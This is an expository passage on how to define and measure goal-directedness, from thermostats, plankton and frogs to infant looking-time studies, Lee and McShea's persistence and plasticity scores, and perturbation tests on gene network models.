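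Conant and Ashby distinguished error-controlled regulation, in which information about the disturbance reaches the regulator only through its effect on the rest of the system, from cause-controlled regulation, in which the information comes directly from the disturbance. A cow uses both to keep its blood at a steady temperature. A centre in its brain increases the heat from the muscles and liver, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if ice-cold air blows past a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain, the temperature there rises without falling first, because the nervous system detects the cold at the skin and responds before the blood cools. The error-controlled reflex ordinarily acts only as a reserve.

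Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can act only after some error has occurred, whereas cause control could in principle be perfect. They are right that cause control can be more accurate, but it needs a way to detect each kind of disturbance and a suitable response to it. Error control can deal with a disturbance that nothing detected in advance. For example, if something cools the cow's blood without first chilling its skin, the reserve saves the cow.

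The frog's strike at a fly also fits the scheme, even though the strike is too fast for feedback to guide it. The fly's position before the strike is a coenetic variable, since it affects both the frog's aim and where the fly will be when the tongue arrives.

### Ashby's restatement

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the leading cyberneticians, worked on Sommerhoff's idea in his private journal, whose index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists entries from 1958 to 1963. He began by putting the idea into set theory. In 1959 he found another way of writing it, and by 1961 he had an algebraic form and was working on how to get from simple equilibrium to directive correlation. He published the set theory in "The Set Theory of Mechanism and Homeostasis", which Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists as a 1962 technical report that appeared again in 1964 and 1967.

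Conant and Ashby gave a short version with three mappings. A mapping is a rule that assigns one result to each input.

- φ takes each disturbance in D to a circumstance in S.
- ρ takes each disturbance in D to an action in R.
- ψ takes each pair of action and circumstance to an outcome in Z.

R is a good regulator for the goal G if, for every disturbance d in D,

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G.

In the matching example, φ(d) = d and ρ(d) = d. If the outcome is the action minus the circumstance, then G contains only 0, and the outcome is 0 for every d. When the action jams, ρ(d) = 2 for every d and the outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, so the system fails the test.

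The notation is general enough to cover quantities that are not numbers and values with no defined distance between them. It can also cover memory if the sets include earlier events. But the formula does not require the action to vary, so if an observer accepted any outcome from −1 to 1, the jammed system would count as a good regulator. To find directive correlation in Sommerhoff's sense, an investigator also has to check that the action changes with d and that mismatched pairs fail.

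For the rest of their paper, Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcomes vary. Their measure was entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes spread more evenly over more possibilities. If the three values of c are equally likely, the entropy is 0 for the working system and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the jammed one. Entropy has the advantage that it works for outcomes one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But a system whose action is always c + 1 also has an entropy of 0, since its outcome is 1 every time, and it never achieves a match. Low entropy is evidence that something is constant, which may not be the outcome the investigator had in mind.

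Using this measure, Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators assigns one action to each circumstance. If a regulator takes different actions in the same circumstance, with different outcomes, shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not the best possible. All the actions a best possible regulator takes in a given circumstance must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them.

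They called such a regulator a "model" of the system it regulates. The word can mislead, because they proved only that there is a rule that assigns an action to each circumstance. In the matching example, the rule is to match the number. The proof does not show that plankton have an internal picture of the pond, nor does it establish the inner representation of a goal that Okasha requires.

### Matched pairs that serve no goal

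Conant and Ashby wrote that Sommerhoff's formulation had withstood twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation. Even if this is true, a definition of having a goal should also exclude things that have none, and directive correlation does this less well. If two thermometers hang outside the same window, the air temperature determines both readings, and they would have agreed whatever the temperature had been. If one thermometer were stuck at 15 degrees, they would agree only when the air was at 15 degrees. If we call one reading the action and the other the circumstance, this case has the same structure as the matching example, but nobody thinks that either thermometer has the goal of agreeing with the other.

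Nagel's independence condition does not exclude the thermometers, because their readings would differ if someone moved one of them indoors. A defender of Sommerhoff could say that agreement is only a relation between the readings, whereas a goal is a later event that the action and the circumstance cause. This reply excludes the thermometers on their own, but it would not exclude them if they were wired to a lamp that comes on whenever they agree, because the two readings would then cause a later event.

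A better reply uses the idea of one correlation serving another. The investigator can ask whether the rule connecting c with the action would change if it stopped leading to the goal. Suppose the circumstance in the matching example becomes 4 − c. A system that keeps its old rule then succeeds only when c is 2. A rat in a comparable position could learn the new rule and return to three successes out of three, and a population could evolve it. If someone repainted the scale on one thermometer, the readings would go on disagreeing. The rat's rule, unlike that of the thermometers, exists partly because it leads to the goal.

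The reply also makes it harder to attribute goals to faulty machines. If someone connected a homing torpedo's rudder backwards, the torpedo would steer away from the ship every time and never learn to do better. By this test, it has no more of a goal than a thermometer, unless the investigator includes in the system the engineers who would notice the fault and rewire it. Anyone who thinks the torpedo has a goal could treat the test as sufficient but not necessary for having one, but would then need another reason to exclude thermometers.

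### The observer's choice of goal

Critics can also object that the observer picks the goal, since G in the set version is whatever outcomes someone decides to call good. A gamekeeper who wanted the pheasant to survive could put all the misses in G and describe the hunter as a bad regulator.

The best reply is that the observer chooses which goal to test, but the system's behavior determines the result. Suppose someone proposes that the goal in the matching example is for the action and the circumstance to add up to 4. The working system's pairs add up to 2, 4 and 6, so it succeeds in one case out of three, no better than the jammed system, and the proposal is wrong. Someone else might propose that the sum should be less than 10. All nine possible pairs meet this goal, so the working system and the jammed system both succeed every time. Since the fit between action and circumstance makes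 no difference to this outcome, the two are not directively correlated with respect to it.

Some rival proposals do better, such as that the goal is an even sum. The working system's pairs always have an even sum, while the jammed system's pairs have one only when c is 2. Five of the nine possible pairs have an even sum, and the working system never uses two of them, (1, 3) and (3, 1). This is only a weak reason to say that its goal is a match rather than an even sum, because a system whose goal is an even sum could still use only three of the five pairs. The investigator can rule out many proposed goals by checking for directive correlation, but will often need further tests to choose between those that remain.

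## Looking for constancy in outcomes and not in actions

After separating the plankton's swimming from the light in the water, the investigator looks for something that stays the same while conditions change. On persistence and plasticity accounts, this has to be an outcome. If the circumstances change and the action doesn't, the outcome will usually change, so a system that keeps an outcome the same has to act differently in different circumstances. If it keeps acting the same way, that is evidence of a routine.

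### Romeo and the iron filings

The argument goes back at least to 1890, when William James compared Romeo with iron filings in *The Principles of Psychology*. The filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

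He made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles at the bottom of a pail rise to the surface, but if someone inverts a jar full of water over them, they lodge under its base. A frog in the same position also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass, it explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim.

James's contrast between the bubbles and the frog depends on the obstacle he chose. To get out of the jar, a bubble would first have to move away from the surface, and it can't. If he had used a tilted sheet of glass, the bubbles would have slid along it and escaped at the upper edge, more like the frog. Getting round one obstacle is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness. James also overstated the case for living things. He said that new conditions change what an intelligent agent does but not the end it reaches, yet a high enough wall would stop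 Romeo from reaching Juliet.

James took the pursuit of an end by a choice of means as the mark of a mind. He thought the idea of the end helped determine what the agent did, and he excluded plant growth and digestion as probably automatic, however useful their results. Persistence and plasticity accounts keep his contrast between fixed ends and varying means but do not require a mind.

The psychologist Fritz Heider used the same contrast to explain how people understand one another. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he argued that we see an event as a person's doing when the end stays fixed and the means vary. A hiker can escape falling stones by taking shelter, because the stones won't change course to hit her. Shelter protects her much less from someone who wants to hit her with a stone, because he can walk around it.

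Describing only an animal's movements can also make its success hard to explain. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, recall a rat that had learned to reach its target by swimming through a flooded maze. After someone drained the maze, the rat ran through it. This was a serious problem for behaviourists who held that the rat had learned to associate the maze with swimming movements, because running uses quite different ones. The rat's behaviour is much less puzzling if we look for constancy in where it ended up.

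### A heater and a timer

For example, suppose a room's temperature is the outside temperature plus the number of degrees the heating adds. One heater has a thermostat that keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees, while another runs on a timer and always adds 20 degrees.

| Outside temperature | Heating with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Heating with timer | Room with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
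| −10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The thermostat keeps the room's temperature constant by varying the heating. The timer always supplies the same heating, so the room's temperature varies as much as the temperature outside. On a day when it is 0 degrees outside, the two heaters look alike, just as the jammed system looked like the working one when c was 2.

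No real thermostat is this accurate. If it works by error control, the room has to drift a little from 20 degrees before the heating changes. To describe this, let x be the room's deviation from 20 degrees once it has settled, d the effect of the weather on the room compared with a day at 0 degrees, and a the heating above or below the usual 20. Then

x = a + d.

Suppose the thermostat adds 9 degrees of heating for each degree the room is too cold, and removes 9 for each degree it is too warm. This gives the rule a = −9x, and substituting it into the first equation gives

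x = −9x + d, so 10x = d, and x = d/10.

The heating is then a = −0.9d. When d is −10, 0 and 10, the heating changes by 9, 0 and −9 degrees, and the room settles at 19, 20 and 21 degrees.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the room's temperature varies. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, the variance of d is about 66.7. Dividing a quantity by 10 divides its variance by 100, so the variance of x is about 0.67. If the heating had stayed at its usual level, a would have been 0 and x would have equalled d, with a variance of about 66.7. The thermostat has therefore removed 99 per cent of the variance the weather would otherwise have caused.

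With a weaker rule, a = −x, the deviation would be half of d and its variance a quarter of the variance of d. Outcome invariance therefore comes in degrees, and "the room stays at 20 degrees" is shorthand for how much less the temperature varies than it would without regulation.

### Why the action can look unrelated to the outcome

The thermostat's heating follows the weather closely. It also depends on the room's temperature, since a = −9x, but this can be hard to see because that temperature varies so little. Suppose an observer's thermometers have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, while the thermostat has its own accurate sensor. Over many days, the heating's correlation with the measured outside temperature will be about −0.94, but its correlation with the measured room temperature will be only about −0.26. If the thermostat were stronger, with a = −99x, this second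 correlation would shrink to about −0.03.

The heating keeps the room's temperature steady, and the better it does this, the weaker the correlation between its output and that temperature. An observer might therefore conclude that the heating responds to the weather and has almost nothing to do with the room.

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, gave psychologists a related warning in the 1970s. According to his theory, organisms act to control what they perceive. Psychologists often apply a stimulus, record the response, and treat the relation between the two as a description of how the organism works. Powers pointed out that if the response cancels the effect of the stimulus on something the organism controls, the relation mostly reflects what it takes to cancel that effect.

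The heater shows why. Let b be the number of degrees by which one unit of heating warms the room, and let k be the strength of the thermostat's response. The two equations become x = ba + d and a = −kx, which together give

a = −kd/(1 + kb).

With k = 9 and b = 1, the heating changes by 0.90 units for each degree of change in the weather. Making the thermostat eleven times as strong (k = 99) raises this to 0.99. Keeping k at 9 but doubling the effect of each unit of heating (b = 2) lowers it from 0.90 to 0.47. Someone who recorded only the weather and the heating would learn a good deal about the heater's effect on the room and very little about the thermostat.

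Taylor writes in *Powers of Perceptual Control*, which develops the theory, that controlled perceptions are "hidden when we see the environmental effects of controlling them". But not every response controls something. The relation between the tap and the kick, for example, may be a fair description of the knee-jerk reflex. To find out whether Powers's warning applies to a response, an investigator has to look for an outcome that the response keeps steady.

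### What the investigator has to show

The evidence for a goal has three parts, and the investigator needs all of them.

1. *The outcome holds.* It stays the same, or nearly the same, over some range of conditions.
2. *The actions vary.* The system does different things in different conditions.
3. *The outcome would have varied if the action had stayed fixed.* This is the fixed-action baseline.

The baseline excludes facts that would have been constant anyway. The saltiness of the tank may stay constant too while the plankton swim up and down, but it would have been just as constant if they had stayed at one depth, so their swimming is no evidence that they regulate salt. The brightness around them would have changed if they had stayed put, so it is a much better candidate for what they regulate.

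The other two parts imply that the actions varied. If a fixed action would have let the outcome vary, and the outcome did not vary, then the action was not fixed. It is still worth checking the actions separately because the investigator can just watch what the system does, whereas finding the baseline takes an experiment or a calculation.

The value at which the investigator fixes the action also matters. For the heater, any value will do. If the heating had stuck at 10 instead of 20, the room would have been 10 degrees colder in all weathers, but the variance would have been the same. Now consider a camera that adjusts its aperture to keep the exposure constant, where exposure is aperture times brightness. When the brightness is 1, 2 and 4, the camera uses apertures of 4, 2 and 1, so the exposure is always 4. Holding the aperture at 2 gives exposures of 2, 4 and 8. Holding it at 0 gives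 no exposure in any light, which would wrongly suggest that brightness makes no difference. The baseline should therefore consist of values that the system actually uses. When the action is a movement through space, random movement is often a more natural comparison than standing still.

A system with a goal doesn't have to respond to every change. Lyttle, Gill and colleagues studied this in *Robustness, flexibility, and sensitivity in a multifunctional motor control model* (2016), using a computer model of feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia californica*. The slug pulls in seaweed with a grasper that repeatedly moves forward, closes and draws back. They used "robustness" to mean how well the model maintained its performance under a perturbation, and "sensitivity" to mean how much its behaviour changed in response.

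The model could run in two modes. It performed better in the more sensitive mode when the pull of the seaweed changed, and better in the less sensitive mode when its internal parameters changed. The changing pull fits the argument for outcomes well, since the model had to change its actions to keep feeding effectively. The changes in internal parameters show that a strong response can also make things worse. On a feeding task with changing demands, the model performed best when it could switch between the modes.

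An investigator who finds that a system did not respond to a change should therefore check whether it needed to. If the change did not affect the outcome, the unchanged action is not evidence that the system was following a routine.

### How infants attribute goals

Experiments with infants suggest that people start to look for constant outcomes very early in life. The experiments rely on habituation, the tendency of infants to look less at a scene as it becomes familiar and longer when something seems new.

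Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, showed nine-month-olds an actor who repeatedly reached for one of two toys. Once the infants were used to this, the toys changed places. According to Kiraly (2003), a screen came down to hide the switch, and the hand stayed still on the toy for as long as the infant looked.

The infants then saw the arm either take a new path to the old toy or take its old path to the other toy. They looked longer at the reach for the other toy, in which the outcome changed but the action did not. The result did not hold when an inanimate object replaced the actor's arm. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that Woodward found this longer looking at six months as well as nine.

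Later researchers have disagreed about whether infants need experience of reaching to recognise the goal of someone else's reach. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham helped three-month-olds to handle toys, either before or after they watched someone else grasp similar ones. Only the infants who had handled the toys beforehand paid attention to the actor's goal. But Woo argues that infants can infer the goals of reaches they cannot yet perform.

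In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds a small circle on a screen jumping over a barrier and touching a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with no barrier in the way. Both groups then saw a screen without a barrier, on which the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large one. The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, even though that movement was familiar. The control group looked equally long at both.

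Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same expectation in nine-month-olds. They found it even after removing cues that the circle was alive or an agent, such as moving by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants attribute goals only to things that look like people or animals.

In Woodward's experiment, the infants could tell the reaches apart by their outcome, but in the experiment with the circles, the outcome was the same in both test scenes, since the small circle touched the large one in each. An unnecessary detour seems to have surprised the infants. Csibra and Gergely explain this by a "principle of rational action", according to which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching the goal in the circumstances.

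Premack and Premack accepted the result but rejected this explanation. They thought the infants had attributed a goal to the circle and expected it to adjust its movements, without judging whether it was rational. They also asked how infants would interpret a ball that jumped higher than it needed to, or a little man who walked to his target backwards or while cleaning his glasses. No theory at the time could predict which of these an infant would accept as pursuing a goal. Persistence and plasticity accounts can count all of them as goal-directed, because they do not require the system to take the shortest route.

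Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) raise another problem for the reaching experiments. Someone who always takes the ball and leaves the bear may want the ball or may be avoiding the bear. Researchers usually assume that the person wants the ball. The infants' looking shows that they connected the actor with a particular choice of toy, but it doesn't show which of these goals, if either, they attributed to the actor.

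All of this evidence is about how observers attribute goals, and it cannot establish what goals are. For example, an experimenter had drawn the small circle's path in advance, so the circle would have gone straight through a new barrier placed in its way. On persistence and plasticity accounts, the circle therefore did not have the goal of touching the other one, and an infant who thought it did was wrong.

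### When an action is also an outcome

Critics can object that the distinction between actions and outcomes depends on how we describe the system. Heating the room by 30 degrees is an action of the heater, but also an outcome of the gas pressure and the valve's position. If the pressure falls by half, the valve has to open twice as far to produce the same heat.

The investigator has to choose a level of description before asking what stays constant, but some answers are still better than others. Consider a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees. On a day when it is −10 degrees outside and the gas pressure fluctuates, the valve moves a great deal while the heating steadily adds about 30 degrees. Someone who watched only on that day might think that the goal was to produce 30 degrees of heating. But when the weather warms up, the heating falls and the room stays at 20 degrees, which shows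 that producing 30 degrees of heating was a means that the thermostat used on cold days.

The argument for outcomes can also apply to dance, though dance seems a harder case because a dancer's goal may be to move in a certain way. The shape of a step is itself an outcome of muscle forces, the weight of the costume and the slope of the stage. If the stage slopes more in the next theatre, the dancer has to use her muscles differently to make the same step, so performing the same steps every evening doesn't make her skill a routine. The figure in a music box also makes the same turns every time, but if someone tilts the box or holds the figure's arm, nothing in the figure changes to restore the turn.

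The same approach can distinguish someone who wants to follow a path from someone who only wants to reach its end. If a tree falls across the path, a commuter will probably take another road, while a pilgrim who cares about the path itself may climb over the tree. Some activities leave little to perturb. If a person's goal is to count silently to ten, an investigator can interrupt her and see whether she starts again, but can't easily measure what she was keeping constant.

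### Fixed rules and new perturbations

A system can also pass the tests by following a fixed rule that links each circumstance to an action. For example, a heater with no thermometer in the room could measure the outside temperature and look up the amount of heating in a list, which gives 30 degrees for −10, 20 for 0 and 10 for 10. The numbers are then exactly those of the perfect thermostat. The room stays at 20 degrees, the heating varies, and a fixed level of heating would have let the room's temperature vary.

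If it is 0 degrees outside and guests warm the room by 5 degrees, the heater with the list still adds 20 and the room reaches 25. The thermostat also follows a fixed rule, a = −9x, but it uses error control, so the room warms by only half a degree.

Nineteenth-century physiologists used this kind of test on frogs. James describes how a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot. If someone amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this. If the acid simply triggered a movement of the right leg, they reasoned, the frog would wave the stump and have no reason to move its left leg. Some frogs did only wave the stump. Friedrich Goltz found that a frog without its brain could still turn over from its back with one leg sewn up, although this took very different movements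 from usual.

James cited these arguments to show what kind of evidence people accept, without saying whether the conclusions about mind were right. The frogs' behavior is impressive evidence of plasticity, but it does not rule out the explanation that they follow a longer list of fixed rules. A frog could have one rule for wiping with the right foot and another for using the left foot if the acid is still there.

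A new perturbation can also defeat a system that responds to the outcome. If a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor by 5 degrees, the heating falls and the room settles 4.5 degrees too cold, while the heater with the list is unaffected. Failing under a new perturbation shows where a system's range ends, and it would be odd to conclude that the thermostat never had the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. The heater with the list also has a range, which covers changes in the weather but not guests. Within that range, its heating is directively correlated with the weather on Sommerhoff's definition.

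A list of rules grows quickly as conditions are added, though. A heater that looks up each combination of conditions separately needs three entries for three levels of outside temperature. If the number of guests, the sunshine and the wind can each take three levels too, it needs 3⁴, or 81, entries. With ten such conditions it needs 59,049. The rule a = −9x stays the same length. Success under many combinations of conditions is therefore better evidence that a system responds to the outcome than success under many values of one condition. The amputated foot was a good test because frogs seem unlikely to have had a separate rule for losing one, but they may well have had a rule for using the other foot whenever the first one missed.

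## Applying perturbations and measuring the response

By this stage the investigator suspects that the plankton keep the water around them at a steady brightness. The investigator tests this in five steps, disturbing the animals and comparing their response with what chance would produce.

1. *Name the candidate goal and decide what counts as a move towards it.* For the plankton, this is any change of depth that brings the brightness around an animal closer to its usual level.
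2. *Choose the starting points and the perturbations.* The investigator might release animals at several depths and use lamps of several strengths, some above the tank and some below.
3. *Set the baseline.* This is how often an animal that swam at random would move towards the goal.
4. *Run many trials.* The investigator should decide in advance how long each one lasts, and should keep the failures in the records.
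5. *Report the range as well as the average.* If the animals succeed in 90 per cent of trials, they may succeed nine times in ten under every lamp, or always under nine lamps and never under the tenth.

### Choosing the perturbations

Playing music to the plankton would be a poor test, because music wouldn't change the brightness around them even if they did nothing. The investigator can check a lamp against the fixed-action baseline by measuring how much the lamp changes the brightness at a single depth.

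The perturbations should also go in both directions and come in several sizes. Animals that swam up whenever it got darker, but ignored extra light, would pass every test that used only shades. A weak lamp may change the brightness too little to matter, while a very strong one may heat the water and kill the animals. It makes sense to start weak and increase the strength until the animals fail. If they never fail, the investigator learns only that the range is at least as wide as the one tested.

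Lee and McShea argue that the nature of the perturbation does not matter for measuring persistence. However a torpedo is knocked off course, its persistence depends on whether it then heads for the ship. The investigator can therefore often use naturally occurring perturbations, such as the small currents that keep deflecting a swimming bacterium. Ignoring the kind of perturbation is convenient but loses information. A torpedo might recover from every wave but never from a decoy that sounds like a ship, so it is worth calculating persistence separately for each kind of perturbation.

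### Persistence as a share of moves

Lee and McShea calculate persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where G is the number of moves towards the goal ("good" moves), N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a randomly moving system would make a good move. The top of the fraction is how much better than chance the system did, and the bottom is how much better it could have done. P is 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance.

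Suppose a system makes 60 good moves in 100. On an open line, where half of all random moves are good, R is 0.5 and

P = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

If only a third of random moves would be good, R is 0.33 and

P = (0.6 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40.

The same 60 moves now give twice the persistence, because they would have been harder to make by luck.

R depends on the layout of the space. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a grid on which a system moves one step at a time along the lines. If the goal lies diagonally from the system, two of its four possible moves are good, so R is 0.5. If the goal is straight ahead, only one is good and R is 0.25. At the edge of the grid there may be three possible moves, one of them good, so R is 0.33. In some corners every possible move is good, so R is 1. The denominator is then 0 and P is undefined, since nothing the system could do there would distinguish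 it from a random walker.

Other attractions can affect the calculation too. If a bacterium seeks both food and light, anyone measuring its persistence towards food has to correct for the pull of the light, and vice versa.

The number of moves also matters, because weak persistence takes far more data to detect. If the moves are independent and R is 0.5, 60 good moves in 100 give a P of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.1, so P is only two standard errors above zero. A system that makes 52 good moves in every 100 has a P of 0.04, and the investigator would need about 2,500 moves to detect it with the same confidence.

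### Plasticity as the directness of a path

Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity is

Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of a line that relates the length of the system's path to its starting distance from the goal. The investigator groups the paths by starting distance, takes the median length in each group and fits a straight line to the medians. A system that always goes straight to the goal travels 10 units from a distance of 10 and 20 units from a distance of 20, so S and Q are both 1. If its typical paths are 20 and 40 units long, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

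The baseline here is a perfectly direct path rather than random movement. Lee and McShea explain that the length of a random walker's path varies too much to have a stable relationship with starting distance.

Nagel and Sommerhoff wanted to know whether a system can reach the goal from various starting points, whereas Q measures how efficiently it gets there. Suppose one dog finds its bowl from every room in the house, but always by a path five times as long as necessary. Its Q is 0.2. Another dog goes straight to the bowl from anywhere in the kitchen but never finds it from any other room. Its Q is 1 if the investigator counts only the runs that end at the bowl, even though the first dog is more plastic on Braithwaite's definition. Reports of Q should therefore include how often the system reached the goal from each starting point.

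### Bacteria in a chemical gradient

Lee and McShea tried both measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel between two reservoirs, only one of which contained an attractive chemical, so the chemical's concentration rose steadily along the channel. *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards the source.

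Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move as good if it led towards the higher concentration. They divided the channel into 11 bands and set R at 0.5, since nothing blocked movement in either direction. Persistence was about 0.04 in most bands. In one of these, 14,510 of 27,803 moves were good, or 52.2 per cent. The bias is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because nine neighbouring bands all had values between 0.03 and 0.05.

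Measuring plasticity requires a point where the bacteria count as having arrived, and the channel has none. The study therefore used an arbitrary goal line across the channel and paths that started up to 100 units away from it, in a recorded area 1,022 units long. The slope was 1.401, which gives a Q of 0.714. With the line 200 units further up the gradient, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502. The study interprets this difference as a sign that plasticity varies with the concentration. But persistence was nearly the same in the 100 units before each line (0.029 and 0.033), so the bacteria were not much better at heading for one line than for the other.

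A more serious problem is that Lee and McShea counted only the paths that reached the line. They acknowledged that these were a small subset, but saw no reason to think that omitting the rest would bias the slope. A simple calculation suggests that it could. Suppose aimless walkers moving in one dimension are equally likely to step towards the goal or away from it, and the investigator stops recording after 10 steps.

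| Starting distance | Walkers that arrive within 10 steps | Median path of those that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 4 |
| 4 | 23% | 6 |
| 6 | 7% | 8 |
| 8 | 1% | 10 |

Most of the walkers that start far away drop out, and the few that remain happen to have gone almost straight to the goal. The median path length grows by as much as the starting distance, so the slope is 1 and these aimless walkers get a perfect Q of 1. Lee and McShea's written instructions require the line to pass through zero, which gives a slope of 1.33 and a Q of 0.75, still higher than either score for the bacteria.

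The bacteria's persistence shows that they were not aimless. But their Q is hard to interpret without knowing what bacteria would score in a channel with no gradient. An investigator could find out by repeating the experiment in one.

### A finger on a warm plate

In the second demonstration, one person looked for a hidden heat source by touch. Lee and McShea drew a 17 by 9 grid on a metal plate and put the source under a random point. The person started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines, about 2.5 centimetres at a time, until he reached the source. They repeated this 40 times, moving the source and letting the old heat fade between runs. They calculated R separately for each band of distance from the source, because the grid and its edges limited the possible moves.

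At distances of up to 12 units from the heat source, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The person first felt the heat at an average distance of 3.9 units. Lee and McShea's counts add up to 275 good moves out of 410 within four units of the source, a persistence of about 0.43, and 267 out of 469 between four and 12 units, a persistence of about 0.19. The average over both areas, 0.31, is too low for the inner area and too high for the outer one.

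The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q was only 0.176. Part of the low score comes from the grid. If the source is three units across and four units up, it is five units away in a straight line, but the shortest path along the grid takes seven steps. Even a perfect searcher would score only 0.71 if every source lay in that direction. Lee and McShea corrected P for the structure of the space but left the same correction of Q to later work. Most of the rest probably comes from the time the person spent searching for heat he could not yet feel.

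### What the scores can compare

The bacteria had lower persistence and higher plasticity than the person, but Lee and McShea warn against treating this as a comparison of the two species, because the tasks and surroundings were too different. They point out that a person in the bacteria's chemical would worry about drowning, not food. A fairer comparison would be between two related species of migrating bird, or between the same person when tired and when rested.

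The investigator also has to know where the goal is before calculating either score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a graded measure that works with a whole class of candidate goals. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this measure gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others.

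Lee and McShea's measures do not apply to a rabbit running away from a fox, because the rabbit is avoiding something and has no particular place to reach. P also gives a tiny move towards the goal the same weight as a large one. No value of P or Q marks where a system starts to have a goal. Lee and McShea designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

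Lee and McShea argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat it as something a system either has or lacks. In their demonstration, the person's persistence varied with his distance from the heat. Everyday cases, such as a rabbit trying to get into a fenced garden or someone driving home after a long day, also seem graded.

A measure can vary continuously even if the property behind it does not. Body temperature comes in degrees, for example, even though someone either has malaria or doesn't. Lee and McShea accept that researchers might eventually find a threshold of persistence above which a system is goal-directed. Their case that goal-directedness comes in degrees is strongest for someone who thinks that having a goal consists in persistence and plasticity, because then a system that overcomes more obstacles is more goal-directed by definition.

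Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, prefer to divide goal-directedness into kinds, distinguishing systems that can model the future consequences of their own possible actions from systems that cannot. On their account, people can have goals as intended future states, but the weather can't. Systems within each kind could still differ in their degree of persistence. But P and Q could not show which kind a system belonged to, because a system that planned its path might take exactly the same path as one that did not.

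Lee and McShea also claim that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They support this by contrasting the bacteria's scores with the person's, which is weak evidence because they themselves warn about comparing the two. Their thought experiment is more convincing. One person works towards a goal constantly but in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer. His persistence is high, but his path is so long that his plasticity is low. Another person mostly makes small, aimless moves but occasionally goes a long way straight towards the goal, so her persistence is low and her plasticity is high.

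The scores differ in these cases because P counts moves and Q measures distances. If every move were instead one unit long, on an open line, a system with persistence P would get closer by an average of P units per move, so from a distance D it would need D/P moves on average. The slope of average path length on distance would be 1/P, and Q would equal P. Whether the two components look independent therefore depends partly on how the investigator divides a path into moves.

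Goal-directedness may have other components too. Lee and McShea suggest the consistency of persistence over time. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also require the action to start and finish in ways that depend on the goal. Persistence and plasticity scores would not reveal that an animal had swum past its food, because both measure only its behavior before it arrives.

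### Perturbing gene networks

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, applied a much larger set of perturbations to computer models of gene regulatory networks, a term they used broadly for networks of genes, proteins and other molecules that affect one another's levels. They took 30 published models and tracked two molecules at a time, so that a network's changing state could be plotted as a path in two dimensions. This gave them 432 systems, each a model with a chosen pair of molecules.

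They did not need to know the goals in advance, because they ran each model without perturbing it and treated the steady state it reached as a candidate goal. They searched for as many of these end states as possible with a program that picked a target on the map, took the earlier run that had ended closest to it, and slightly changed that run's starting levels. On average, 290 runs of this program found a wider spread of end states than 900 runs from random starting levels.

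Etcheverry and colleagues then repeated a representative tenth of the runs from the same starting levels, with three kinds of perturbation:

- *noise*, which randomly changed the levels of the molecules at intervals;
- *pushes*, which suddenly moved the system to another point on the map;
- *walls*, which blocked part of the path the system would otherwise have taken.

Each of the three kinds of perturbation had six settings, with three random perturbations per setting, making 54 tests per path. The perturbations were scaled to the path, with pushes of 5 to 15 per cent of its extent. Researchers who test how animals find their way home make a similar adjustment, because a displacement that challenges an ant would barely affect a sea turtle.

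Their measure, sensitivity, was the average distance between the usual endpoint and the endpoints after perturbation, divided by the extent of the undisturbed path. If a path extends over 5 units and the perturbed runs end an average of half a unit from the usual endpoint, the sensitivity is 0.1. A perfectly robust end state has a sensitivity of 0.

Etcheverry and colleagues describe the median sensitivity as relatively low, but sensitivity varied widely between systems. One system nearly always returned to its original path after a push, even though that path had several loops and detours. Another tended to continue parallel to its original path and end somewhere else, as we would expect if nothing compensated for the push.

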